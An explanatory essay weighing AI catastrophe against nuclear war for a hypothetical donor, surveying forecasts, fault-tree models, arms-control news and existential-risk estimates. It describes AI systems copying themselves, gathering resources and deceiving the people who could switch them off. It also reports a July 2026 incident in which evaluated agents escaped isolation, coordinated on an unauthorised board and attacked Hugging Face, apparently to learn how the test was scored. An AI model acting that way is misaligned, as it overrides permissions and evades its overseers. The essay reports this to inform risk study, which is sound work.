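# Choosing between AI risk and nuclear risk: how to divide limited effort, and whether to prepare personally

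## The choice an individual faces

AI risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe because people lose control of it, someone misuses it or it provokes a war. Nuclear risk is the chance of a catastrophe from states using nuclear weapons in war. Governments, foundations and research institutes work on both. Most private citizens do nothing about either risk, but they can join this work by giving money, volunteering or changing careers. Some people turn instead to personal preparedness, meaning steps that raise their own household's chance of surviving, such as storing food and water or moving away from a likely target.

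Ruth, a hypothetical person, is 38 and keeps the accounts of a water company in an American city, where she lives with her husband and their daughter. An air force base is 25 kilometres away. The family has $40,000 in savings, and Ruth can spare about $3,000 a year and five hours a week.

She could put that toward reducing AI risk. She might give to a group that studies how to keep AI systems under control, do its bookkeeping in the evenings, press her representatives for stricter laws, or even leave the water company to do such work full time. She could help reduce nuclear risk in the same ways, through organisations that campaign for arms control, study crises and false alarms, or develop resilient foods, which farmers and factories could produce with little or no sunlight after a war. Or she could spend the money on preparing personally, by buying stored water, several weeks of food, a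 battery radio and perhaps, one day, a house farther from the base.

The fourth option is to do nothing about either danger. The $3,000 then goes where it would have gone anyway, such as a retirement account, swimming lessons, or a malaria charity. The other three options are better only if they are worth more than that use of the money. Ruth can also combine options.

### How each catastrophe could happen

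Each side in a nuclear war could expect the other to strike back, so it is hard to imagine a leader calmly deciding to start one. In *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, the Harvard nuclear policy scholar Matthew Bunn (2026) describes other ways one could begin: escalation that no leader intended, a false alarm, a field commander acting without authority, or a leader who believes that a limited strike would prevent defeat and go unanswered. Bunn divides the path to nuclear use into peace, crisis, conflict and use, and recommends action at every stage. He considers preventing crises most important, and says this depends partly on deterrence but mainly on foreign policy. Ruth can influence foreign policy only through politics and the people who advise governments.

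A nuclear war would kill in several ways, and the slowest, famine, might be the worst. If an 800-kiloton weapon, a common size for Russian long-range missiles, exploded over New York, blast and radiation would kill nearly everyone within about 2.5 kilometres. Most houses would collapse out to 6.5 kilometres, and people with a clear view of the fireball would suffer third-degree burns as far as 10 kilometres away. Up to two million people could die. An explosion near the ground also throws up soil and debris that come down as fallout, radioactive dust that can kill people well downwind. If enough smoke from burning cities reached the upper atmosphere, it would dim the sun for years, causing a nuclear winter. The resulting crop failures could starve people in countries that no missile had hit. Scientists dispute how much smoke would rise, though Bunn cites modelling in which even a war between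 India and Pakistan causes a milder "nuclear fall". Trade would break down as well. New Zealand could perhaps grow enough to feed itself through a nuclear winter, but it imports all its refined fuel. Without diesel for tractors and lorries, and without imported fertiliser, its harvests would shrink and much of the food would not reach the cities.

Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, so accounts of one rest far more on argument than on measurement. In a loss-of-control scenario, developers train a system with goals they did not intend, and it becomes capable enough to pursue them against resistance. It might copy itself, gather money and computing power, or deceive the people who could switch it off. One worry is that it would gain access to nuclear weapons. Command systems for these weapons are not connected to outside networks, but Bunn notes that neither was Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz,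 which the Stuxnet computer worm still infected. An AI system might also persuade people to give it access or to carry out its aims. Bunn adds that nuclear weapons are only one of many tools such systems could use to do catastrophic harm.

People could also misuse an AI system that obeys them. A small group could use one to develop a biological weapon or bring down power grids, and a government could use one to make itself impossible to remove. The remaining path is conflict. AI speeds up battle, which leaves people less time to decide well. Bad advice from an AI system could turn a standoff into a crisis, and AI-guided surveillance and drones could make a state fear that a first strike would destroy its missiles on the ground. Bunn reports that all the nuclear-armed states have committed to keeping humans in control of launch decisions, but those humans will act on information that AI has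 helped to produce. Bunn thinks we mostly do not understand these effects, and allows that AI could also help negotiators find a way out of a crisis. A nuclear war that AI helped to start would count under both risks, so anyone comparing the two should avoid counting it twice.

### Three aims that people mix up

When Ruth says she wants to "do something about catastrophe", she could mean any of three things. She may want to protect the long-term future by preventing an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been. Longtermists, who give great weight to people who may live in the far future, put this aim first. She may want to save people who are alive now. Under that aim, how bad a global catastrophe is depends on how many people it kills. Such a catastrophe kills many millions, and although humanity may recover,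 recovery centuries later does little to make up for the deaths. Or she may want herself, her husband and her daughter to survive.

Most people hold all three aims at once and switch between them in conversation, but the arithmetic can rank the options differently for each aim. The figures that follow are invented and only illustrate how this can happen with the same set of facts.

Suppose $3,000 given to AI work lowers by one in a billion the chance of a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people. Suppose the same sum given to nuclear work lowers by five in a billion the chance of a war that kills two billion. If that war happens, assume Ruth has an even chance of dying in it and humanity has a one in a thousand chance of never recovering. Suppose also that the war has a 1 percent chance of happening, and that $3,000 of supplies raises each family member's chance of surviving it by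 five percentage points.

| Use of the $3,000 | Fall in the chance of existential catastrophe | Expected lives saved among people now alive | Fall in Ruth's own chance of dying |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk | 1 in a billion | 8 | 1 in a billion |
| Nuclear risk | 5 in a trillion | 10 | 2.5 in a billion |
| Household | about zero | 0.0015 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Nothing | zero | zero | zero |

AI work ranks first in the first column, nuclear work in the second and home supplies in the third, but the margins differ greatly. Nuclear work leads only narrowly in the second column, and AI work would overtake it if the gift to nuclear work achieved half as much. In the first column AI work leads by a factor of 200, and the order would change only if the war had more than a one-in-five chance of permanently ending humanity's prospects. The supplies protect Ruth herself about 200,000 times as well as the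 gift to nuclear work does, because slightly reducing a danger shared by billions of people saves many lives in expectation but barely changes the risk to any one person. Better estimates could easily reorder the second column, but they are much less likely to show that stored food protects the far future or that a donation protects Ruth.

The row for doing nothing holds zeros only because the table leaves out what Ruth would otherwise have done with the money. If she would have given it to a malaria charity, the middle column of that row needs a nonzero entry, and with real figures the donation might rival the other options.

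### What extra effort is worth

The invented table took for granted the hardest quantity to find, which is how far $3,000 moves a risk. People who try to direct charity by evidence usually break that quantity into three parts. Importance is the good that would come from solving a given share of the problem. Tractability is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in effort would solve. Neglectedness is how little money and work the problem receives for its size, and it fixes how large a percentage increase one more dollar represents. Multiplied together, the parts give the good that an extra dollar does:

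(good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

This product is the marginal value of effort, which is the good done by the next dollar or hour, given what others already spend. It can be higher for the smaller problem. Suppose one problem would do ten times the harm of another but already receives a hundred times the money, and a 1 percent increase in funding solves the same share of each. An extra dollar then does only a tenth as much good on the larger problem. Ruth is adding $3,000 to budgets that other people have already set, and the best projects in a well-funded field are probably already funded. She would have to consider the total size of each risk and the total spent on it if she were dividing the whole world's budget.

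The formula has weak points. Returns may rise for a while in a very new field, because researchers can check each other's work once there are several of them. Neglect can be a warning as well as an opportunity, because funders sometimes avoid a problem after finding that nothing helps. Effort can also have negative marginal value, as when a clumsy campaign hardens the opposition. The best place to give money may also differ from the best place to give time. An organisation with plenty of donors and chaotic accounts would gain more from Ruth's five hours a week than from her cheque.

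### Where things stand in late 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic (broadly, long-range) warheads each, set agreed definitions of what counted, and given each side ways to check the other. Arms control analysts Lewis and Stein (2026) write in *(Just Like) New START is Over* that American submarines can now go to sea with more warheads aboard. The navy can probably also reopen launch tubes it had disabled to comply with the treaty, and Russia would not know about either change.

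It is less clear what the two governments agreed to do in the meantime. Lewis and Stein, speaking two days after the expiry, discussed a reported handshake deal to stay within the old limits for six months. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), by the director of a Washington advocacy group, says President Trump turned down President Putin's offer to keep respecting those limits. Both accounts could be right, since Putin had proposed a full year rather than six months. Either way, neither side could verify what the other did, a six-month deal would have run out in August, and by December there were still no negotiations on a successor.

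On 19 November Trump and Putin met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, where the three leaders reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The United States and Russia are each believed to hold more than 5,000 warheads and China more than 600, which gives China less reason to accept limits, according to an Associated Press report in the Brandon Sun, *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). Flying home, Trump told Reuters that an agreement to limit weapons was "a very hard thing for me as a president to do", as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump says after talks with Xi and Putin a deal limiting nuclear* (2026). No nuclear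 agreement had followed by early December.

The value of the promised dialogue depends on what officials do next. The day before the summit, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, said in *Trump, Xi, and Putin’s nuclear moment* (2026) that a commitment by the leaders together with clear directives to begin talks would be significant. The leaders have made the commitment, but the public record contains little about directives beyond the Chinese foreign minister's remark that the three countries would keep coordinating at working level. The Arms Control Association notes that the same three powers, with Britain and France, have held a formal nuclear dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. One small hopeful sign is that Xi's statement did not repeat China's usual demand that Washington and Moscow make deep cuts first, according to the Arms Control Association's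 *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

For Ruth, the collapse of the treaty system makes nuclear work more important because it leaves more to repair. It also makes the work less tractable, since presidents find cuts "very hard".

AI has moved faster than diplomacy. AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, now often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading laboratories and do a growing share of the research there, including research on AI. International limits on AI are thin too: The Korea Times reported that Trump said in Shenzhen that he and Xi agreed on the value of guardrails. The warheads will very probably still be there in ten years, but if AI systems go on speeding up their own development, a donation that Ruth puts off until then could arrive after the choices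 it was meant to influence.

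## How likely each catastrophe is

The example of Ruth's $3,000 used an invented 1 percent chance of nuclear war, with no time period. Published estimates can look almost as arbitrary. According to *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk*, assessments of the likelihood of nuclear war rest largely on intuition and range from zero to certainty. Researchers have tried to improve on these by counting the years without a nuclear war, modelling the steps that could lead to one, and collecting forecasts. Estimates of AI risk rest almost entirely on forecasts.

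### Counting quiet years

The simplest method divides the number of nuclear wars by the number of years in which one could have happened. In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) calculate one war in 72 years, or 1.4 percent a year, to explain why this method misleads. The one war counted was in 1945, when only the United States had the bomb and so had no nuclear retaliation to fear. The danger also changes with politics, so an average over seven decades may not fit the present year. Several crises and false alarms could have ended in war, which suggests that the real rate was higher than 1.4 percent. A large enough war might also leave nobody to count it, so anyone able to look back will find that no such war has happened.

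There has been no nuclear war since 1945, which puts an upper limit on the risk but no lower limit. If the chance of nuclear war were r in every year, the chance of none in the 81 years since Nagasaki would be (1 − r)^81. That falls to 5 percent when r is about 3.6 percent, so a yearly risk much above that is hard to reconcile with the record. But the chance of 81 years without nuclear war would be 44 percent at a yearly risk of 1 percent, and 99 percent at a yearly risk of 0.01 percent. The record is therefore little help in choosing between those two rates, although one is a hundred times the other.

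The long peace between the great powers is also weak evidence that large wars have become less likely. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) models the wars of 1823 to 2003 as if large ones broke out at a constant rate. Under that assumption, a stretch as peaceful as 1940 to 2003 still occurs 62 percent of the time. The same model gives a 43 percent chance per century of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War. The model leaves out nuclear deterrence, which may have made such wars rarer, but several peaceful decades are not enough to show that it has.

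### Modelling the steps to war

Although a full-scale nuclear war has never happened, a model can estimate its chance from events that could lead to one, such as false alarms. Baum and colleagues explain an early example by the cryptographer Martin Hellman. It assumes that incidents that could set off a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis occur at a rate of 0.06 a year, and that a third of them do set one off. Each crisis then has a 10 to 50 percent chance of leading to nuclear use, and each use has a 10 to 50 percent chance of growing into full-scale war. Multiplying the four numbers gives a risk of between 0.02 and 0.5 percent a year. The first two numbers are based on history, though on only three incidents, and the other two are based on judgment. Hellman puts the risk of deterrence failing by any route at around 1 percent a year.

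*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) examines a narrower danger, in which American or Russian leaders mistake a false alarm for an attack and launch what they believe is a counterattack. It uses a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The model multiplies the probabilities of failures that must occur together, and adds the rates of routes that could each lead to the accident on their own.

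In the American system, officers hold a first conference when one set of sensors, such as satellites, gives a warning. They hold a second if another set, such as radar, confirms it. A high-confidence warning then goes to the president, who may have only minutes to decide. From 1977 to 1983, the first conference met between 43 and 255 times a year, and the second met either twice a year or not at all. No false alarm is known to have reached the president in the United States. In 1995, one reached the Russian president after a Norwegian research rocket resembled a missile fired from a submarine, but Russia's leaders did not fire.

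The route is shorter during a crisis, because a single unexplained warning may be enough to reach the leaders. Barrett and colleagues assumed a crisis chance of between 0 and 6 percent a year, most likely 2 percent, with each crisis lasting 13 to 30 days. For each type of alarm, in calm and in crisis, they calculated:

yearly rate of mistaken launch = yearly rate of alarms × chance that an alarm reaches the leaders × chance that they launch

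They added the results and repeated the calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing the uncertain inputs from ranges. The median was 0.9 percent a year and the mean 2 percent, with 90 percent of results between 0.02 and 7 percent. The median fell to 0.3 percent if they assumed that leaders would never believe an alarm in calm times.

The least reliable estimate is the chance that leaders launch, since none ever has. For an event that has not occurred in n opportunities, the model uses a standard statistical formula that gives an average probability of 1/(n + 2). With one opportunity, as in 1995, that is one in three. With so little data, the result depends mostly on the formula's starting assumption. The American alarm counts are now more than forty years old, and Barrett and colleagues assume that Russia's system works in much the same way. They think that some of their inputs are too high,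 but that routes they left out could make the total too low. They recommend giving more weight to the ranges than to any single figure.

### Asking experts and forecasters

*Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a National Academies study that the US Congress ordered, concluded that expert judgment is often all that analysts have. Early surveys produced high estimates. In 1997 the median estimate among 11 nuclear experts was a 29 percent chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat by 2047. In 2005 Senator Richard Lugar's survey of 79 security experts found a median estimate of 20 percent for a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack occurred, but that was the likelier outcome even at 20 percent. Barrett and colleagues suspect that the survey's design inflated the estimates.

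*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, October 2024) is the largest such survey, a joint project of the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. In it, 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts) estimated the chance that, by 2045, incidents involving nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. To qualify, experts needed five years of relevant work, or two years and a graduate degree. Participants also had to explain their reasoning, and the median participant spent nine hours on this survey and a second one about policies.

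The median expert answered 5 percent and the median superforecaster 1 percent. In a separate group of 401 members of the American public, the median was 10 percent. The middle half of the experts' answers ranged from 1 to 18.5 percent, and the middle half of the superforecasters' from 0.15 to 2.3 percent. People who gave high forecasts cited conflicts between nuclear powers, the spread of weapons and the decay of arms control. Those who gave low forecasts pointed to the strength of deterrence and how long the world has gone without nuclear weapons being used, and some doubted that a war would kill 10 million people unless it destroyed major cities.

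Participants also said how particular events would change their forecasts. Violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the median participant's estimate, and a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double the median expert's. A summit between adversaries would not change the median estimate, so Ruth has little reason to feel much safer after Shenzhen. The forecasts were made before New START ended. Its end fits the pattern that worried the more pessimistic participants, but nobody has measured how much it would have changed the forecasts.

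Williams and colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence for forecasting skill comes from questions settled within one to six months. Even when questions settle quickly, skill at forecasting rare events is hard to check. In autumn 2022 the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance that Russia would detonate a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year at 16 percent, and six weeks later Good Judgment, another forecasting organisation, put it at 5 percent, according to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023). Russia did not do so, but the two forecasts had given that outcome chances of 84 and 95 percent, so it hardly shows which forecast was better.

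### From a long forecast to a yearly rate

To compare a forecast for 2045 with a model of yearly risk, Ruth has to put both on the same scale. Suppose the risk, r, is the same in each of the 20 years from the survey to 2045. The chance of getting through all of them is (1 − r)^20, which for the median expert equals 95 percent. Taking the twentieth root gives:

1 − r = 0.95^(1/20) = 0.9974, so r is about 0.26 percent a year

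The superforecasters' 1 percent over 20 years converts to an annual rate, r, of about 0.05 percent, since 0.99^(1/20) = 0.9995. The public's 10 percent converts to 0.53 percent a year. The middle half of the experts' estimates runs from 0.05 to 1 percent a year, so credible estimates from nuclear experts can differ by a factor of twenty.

Respondents to the 2024 survey estimated the chance of an inadvertent attack, as Barrett and colleagues define it, anywhere in the world before 2030. The median was 1.3 percent for experts and 0.1 percent for superforecasters, or roughly 0.2 and 0.02 percent a year. Both are considerably lower than the fault tree's median of 0.9 percent a year, which covers only the United States and Russia.

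Yearly rates are safe for comparing forecasts but less so for calculating risk over a century. *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* points out that people are unsure of the true rate, and each year without nuclear war is some reason to lower their estimate. At a fixed rate of 5 percent a year, the chance of a century without nuclear war is 0.6 percent. In the essay's example, that chance is 17 percent if the estimate starts at 5 percent but falls as years pass without a war.

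### Why forecasts of escalation disagree

Much of the disagreement is about what would happen once a crisis began. For the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), 36 nuclear specialists, country experts and skilled forecasters attended workshops on North Korea, Russia and China. Each workshop used four imaginary crises set in 2029, all beginning with 25 deaths. Participants estimated the chance of moving from each stage to the next: 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, its use of a nuclear weapon in the region, American nuclear use, and a nuclear strike on a US state. They could also allow for a crisis that skipped stages.

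For one of the Chinese crises, participants' estimates of the probability of an all-out war differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If that crisis happened again every second, the expected wait for such a war would be about eleven seconds by the most pessimistic estimate and more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by the most optimistic.

The estimates vary so widely partly because participants multiplied the chances of five steps. Someone who gives each step a 10 percent chance gets one in 100,000, while someone who gives each step 1 percent gets one in 10 billion. The participants also disagreed about how a war would escalate. In discussion they stressed that escalation would be unpredictable, but each typically assigned 70 to 75 percent of the chance of all-out war to a single route. For every crisis, participants between them named five to eight different routes as the most likely.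 About half gave answers implying that the original quarrel would affect whether leaders could control a war after the first nuclear use, and the rest gave answers implying that it would not.

Expertise did not explain the differences. The method may have widened them, since some participants struggled with conditional probabilities, and many of the smallest estimates probably meant "almost impossible". The 2024 survey's answers were much closer together, perhaps because people asked a single question tend to give familiar answers such as 1 or 5 percent, in which case the agreement partly reflects habit. The Carnegie Endowment advises forecasters to give at most one significant figure and state the uncertainty. The experts' estimate of 0.26 percent a year would then be given as 0.3 percent, with a wide margin of uncertainty.

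### Forecasts of an AI catastrophe

There is no long historical record for estimating the risk from AI, and no log of false alarms to use in a fault tree. The best-known forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. In the tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts, discussed them in teams and tried to persuade each other. In one set of questions, they estimated how likely each danger was to kill more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period.

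The median domain expert gave an AI catastrophe a 12 percent chance by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 2.1 percent. For a nuclear catastrophe, the figures were 8 and 4 percent. The experts' estimate was nearly six times the superforecasters' for AI, but only twice theirs for nuclear weapons. AI experts may have seen something the generalists missed, or the field may attract people who already worry about AI and so forecast higher risks. The final results could not show which explanation was right, because most of the period to 2100 was still ahead.

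Developments since then suggest that forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI would improve. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them in September 2026, 14 years before that deadline (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, 2026). The panel also mostly forecast much slower progress than AI company leaders, who warned of imminent superintelligence. Faster progress leaves less time to make systems safe, so it is a reason to raise the 2022 estimates for the next few years, though it does not show that capable systems will turn on people.

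In the most widely quoted survey, AI researchers estimated in 2023 the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median of the 1,321 answers was 5 percent, but a minority of very high answers raised the mean to 16.2 percent. The question had no deadline, so the answers can't be converted to a yearly rate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a mean of 14.4 percent for extinction within 100 years, or about 0.16 percent a year.

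The answer can depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard University answered a slightly altered version of the question. Before the event, the median answer was between 40 and 60 percent. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on AI risk, and they answered at least two years after the researchers did.

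Public figures disagree even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists estimates of the chance of "doom" from below 0.01 percent, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9 percent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and notes that "doom" can mean extinction to one person and permanent disempowerment to another. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) separates the chance of extinction this century from the chance of extinction if AI arrives that outperforms people at all economically valuable work. Someone who thinks such AI has a 50 percent chance of arriving this century and, if it arrives, a 10 percent chance of killing everyone could honestly answer either 5 or 10 percent.

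*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026), a newer study, reports the judgments of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts rated the risks anonymously over three rounds in late 2025 and saw each other's reasoning between rounds, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. They gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which works out to at least 2.1 percent a year for each. But the list includes discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy, and the panel put every item above 5 percent, so "catastrophic" can hardly mean mass death here. The study is good evidence that experts expect serious harm soon, but not that they expect extinction.

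In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reported how 241 AI models answered the researchers' question from 2023. The models learned from text in which people had already argued about these numbers, so their 10 percent reflects that debate more than it adds a new opinion.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, personally estimated in September 2026 that the risk of human extinction within a decade is above 10 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). That is at least 1 percent a year, six times the rate implied by the tournament's AI experts, whose estimate was for a less severe event. Hubinger judged current models to be low-risk, so his estimate concerns systems that do not exist yet. It deserves more attention because he works in the industry and knows the technology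 closely, but it is still one person's judgment, and nobody can check it against a record of similar forecasts.

### What the July 2026 break-in changes

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored.

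The incident shows that several steps in the loss-of-control scenario can happen in practice. Agents got around their isolation, coordinated in large numbers and attacked a real company's systems, all without permission. Anyone who gave a low estimate because such steps seemed far-fetched should raise it.

The incident does not show that the agents wanted power or would have fought to avoid being switched off. They were being tested on hacking, so attacking computers was close to their task, and they seem to have had a narrow aim. One incident also isn't enough to estimate how likely a catastrophe is, just as the Norwegian rocket incident isn't enough to estimate how likely nuclear war is.

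How much such a break-in should change a person's estimate depends on what they expected beforehand. Suppose they gave an AI catastrophe a 5 percent chance and think the break-in is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. Their estimate should then rise to about 9.5 percent. If they think careless testing would produce break-ins equally often in both worlds, their estimate should stay at 5 percent.

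### Comparing the two risks

The surveys cover very different events. Ten million deaths would be about one in 800 of the people now alive. The tournament's threshold, 10 percent of humanity, is 80 times higher, and permanent disempowerment might leave most people alive. Yet the superforecasters' estimates from 2022 and 2024 imply the same yearly nuclear risk, about 0.05 percent, even though a war that kills 10 million or more people must be at least as likely as one that kills 800 million or more. Different people answered in different years, but the match still suggests that twofold or threefold gaps between surveys mean little.

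Timing matters more for AI risk than for nuclear risk. Nuclear war is mainly a state risk, which accumulates every year the arsenals exist. AI takeover is closer to a transition risk, which humanity runs once, as it introduces systems more capable than people. The tournament's nuclear experts implied a nearly constant risk of about 0.12 percent a year until 2050 and 0.10 percent afterwards. Its AI experts implied 0.04 percent a year before 2030, 0.24 percent from then until 2050 and 0.15 percent after that. An average to 2100 hides the higher risk between 2030 and 2050, and if AI is advancing faster than the experts expected, that period may already have begun.

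A state has used nuclear weapons in one war, and no AI takeover has happened. The difference in precedent is smaller than this suggests, because the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki fell far below the tournament's threshold, and many of its forecasters counted no past nuclear catastrophes. Still, nuclear forecasters can reason from real arsenals, known launch procedures and decades of near misses, while AI forecasters have to guess what future systems will be able to do and what they will try to do.

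The groups of respondents also differ, since people who study a danger may have chosen it because they already feared it. The tournament's superforecasters give the fairest comparison because the same people judged both dangers by the same threshold. They thought a nuclear catastrophe about twice as likely as an AI one. The experts, each judging their own field, thought an AI catastrophe more likely. Progress in AI since 2022 probably favours the experts' ranking, though the end of New START has raised the nuclear risk too. For now, Ruth could defend a yearly rate anywhere from a few hundredths of a percent to about 1 percent for either risk, so she cannot decide where to put her effort from likelihood alone.

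The rates below assume equal risk in every year of the forecast period. A dash in the last column means the question had no deadline.

| Event | Date | Group | Chance given | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons used in combat by 2047 | 1997 | 11 nuclear experts | 29% | 0.7% |
| Nuclear attack within 10 years | 2005 | 79 security experts | 20% | 2.2% |
| Crisis like Cuba's leads to full-scale nuclear war | 2008 | Model explained by Baum and colleagues | Yearly figure | 0.02–0.5% |
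| Mistaken US or Russian nuclear launch | 2013 | Model by Barrett and colleagues | Yearly figure | 0.9% |
| Nuclear weapons kill over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 2022 | 13 nuclear experts in the tournament | 8% | 0.11% |
| Same | 2022 | 88 superforecasters in the tournament | 4% | 0.05% |
| Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million people by 2045 | 2024 | 110 nuclear experts, Williams and colleagues | 5% | 0.26% |
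| Same | 2024 | 41 superforecasters, same study | 1% | 0.05% |
| Same | 2024 | 401 members of the US public, same study | 10% | 0.53% |
| AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 2022 | AI experts in the tournament | 12% | 0.16% |
| Same | 2022 | Superforecasters in the tournament | 2.1% | 0.03% |
| AI causes extinction within 100 years | 2023 | AI researchers | 14.4% (mean) | 0.16% |
| AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | 5% | – |
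| Same, slightly reworded | Published 2026 | Audience at a Harvard event | 40–60% | – |
| "Catastrophic outcomes" within 5 years, for each of 18 kinds of AI risk | Late 2025 | 272 experts, Noetel | At least 10% | At least 2.1% |
| Human extinction within a decade | September 2026 | Evan Hubinger | Above 10% | Above 1% |
| AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment | November 2026 | 241 language models | 10% | – |

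## How much lasting harm each would do

AI and nuclear catastrophes differ more in the lasting harm they would do than in how likely they are. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament thought a nuclear catastrophe was more likely than an AI catastrophe, but they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

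| Median forecast to 2100 | Kills over 10% of humanity | Extinction | Second figure as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Nuclear, nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% | 7% |
| AI, superforecasters | 2.1% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI, AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |

Both groups thought an AI catastrophe was much more likely than a nuclear one to cause human extinction, though the last column is only a rough guide because it divides one median by another. A nuclear war stops when the weapons run out or the leaders end it. The smoke clears within years, and survivors can start to rebuild. An AI system that had seized control would still be there, and might have reasons to keep people from recovering. Some AI disasters, such as an epidemic started by someone misusing a model, would be more like a nuclear war in this respect.

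If Ruth counts only people alive now, a war that kills two billion is a quarter as bad as the extinction of all eight billion. If she also counts everyone who would have been born later, perhaps trillions of people, extinction could be thousands of times worse than a war from which humanity recovers. A small chance of extinction can then outweigh a large chance of such a war.

### Ord's estimates

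The best-known estimates of existential risk come from the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, and about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. His definition covers extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a permanent regime that people cannot escape. A war that killed billions would not count if the survivors' descendants eventually rebuilt civilisation.

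These estimates are one careful person's judgments, and Ord warns that each could easily be three times too high or too low. If his AI estimate were three times too high and his nuclear estimate three times too low, the AI risk would still be eleven times the nuclear risk.

### Grilo's calculation

In 2024 Vasco Grilo, a researcher who worked as a contractor for a charity that studies resilient foods, estimated a far lower yearly chance of human extinction from nuclear war, 5.93 × 10^-12, or about one in 170 billion.

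Grilo fitted 111 statistical models to combatant deaths in past wars and extrapolated them to a war large enough to kill everyone. This gave a yearly chance of 6.36 × 10^-14 for such a war.

The second input follows the steps by which a nuclear war could cause extinction:

1.31% (a nuclear attack in a given year) × 4.22% (too little food worldwide, if there is an attack) × 0.0001% (extinction, if there is too little food) = 5.53 × 10^-10

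The first number is converted from a forecast on the website Metaculus, whose users gave a 29 percent chance of a nuclear attack before 2050. For the second, Grilo simulated a million wars with different numbers of explosions, shares of weapons aimed at cities and amounts of soot. A war counted as causing a worldwide food shortage if it put more than 84 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. With more soot than that, there would be less than 1,910 kilocalories of food per person a day, even if it were shared perfectly. The third number, one in a million, is based on the typical lifespan of a mammal species, which is about a million years.

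Grilo then took the geometric mean of the two inputs, which means multiplying them and taking the square root:

√(6.36 × 10^-14 × 5.53 × 10^-10) = 5.93 × 10^-12

For AI, Grilo guessed a yearly extinction risk of 0.001 percent, about 1.7 million times the nuclear figure. Grilo also estimated that nuclear work received about 35 times as much money, and concluded that donors concerned with extinction should prefer AI. On this view, donors should compare nuclear projects with malaria charities by the lives they save. The conclusion goes against the interests of Grilo's employer, which makes it slightly more credible. But the AI figure relies much less on calculation than the nuclear one. Grilo started from the same million-year lifespan of mammal species and raised the resulting risk tenfold by judgment.

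### Is one in 170 billion believable?

A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, for physical reasons. An 800-kiloton weapon kills nearly everyone within an area of about 20 square kilometres, so it would take around 175,000 of them to cover the world's urban land. The nine nuclear powers have about 12,000 warheads in total, many of them smaller. Fallout that kills quickly covers limited areas, mostly downwind of the targets. Famine could reach everywhere, but its severity would vary. In crop and fishery models by Xia and colleagues (2022), Australia's output of major crops and sea fish was above normal in the second year of even the worst nuclear winter they studied. Tournament forecasters made similar points about New Zealand, Madagascar and the Pacific islands.

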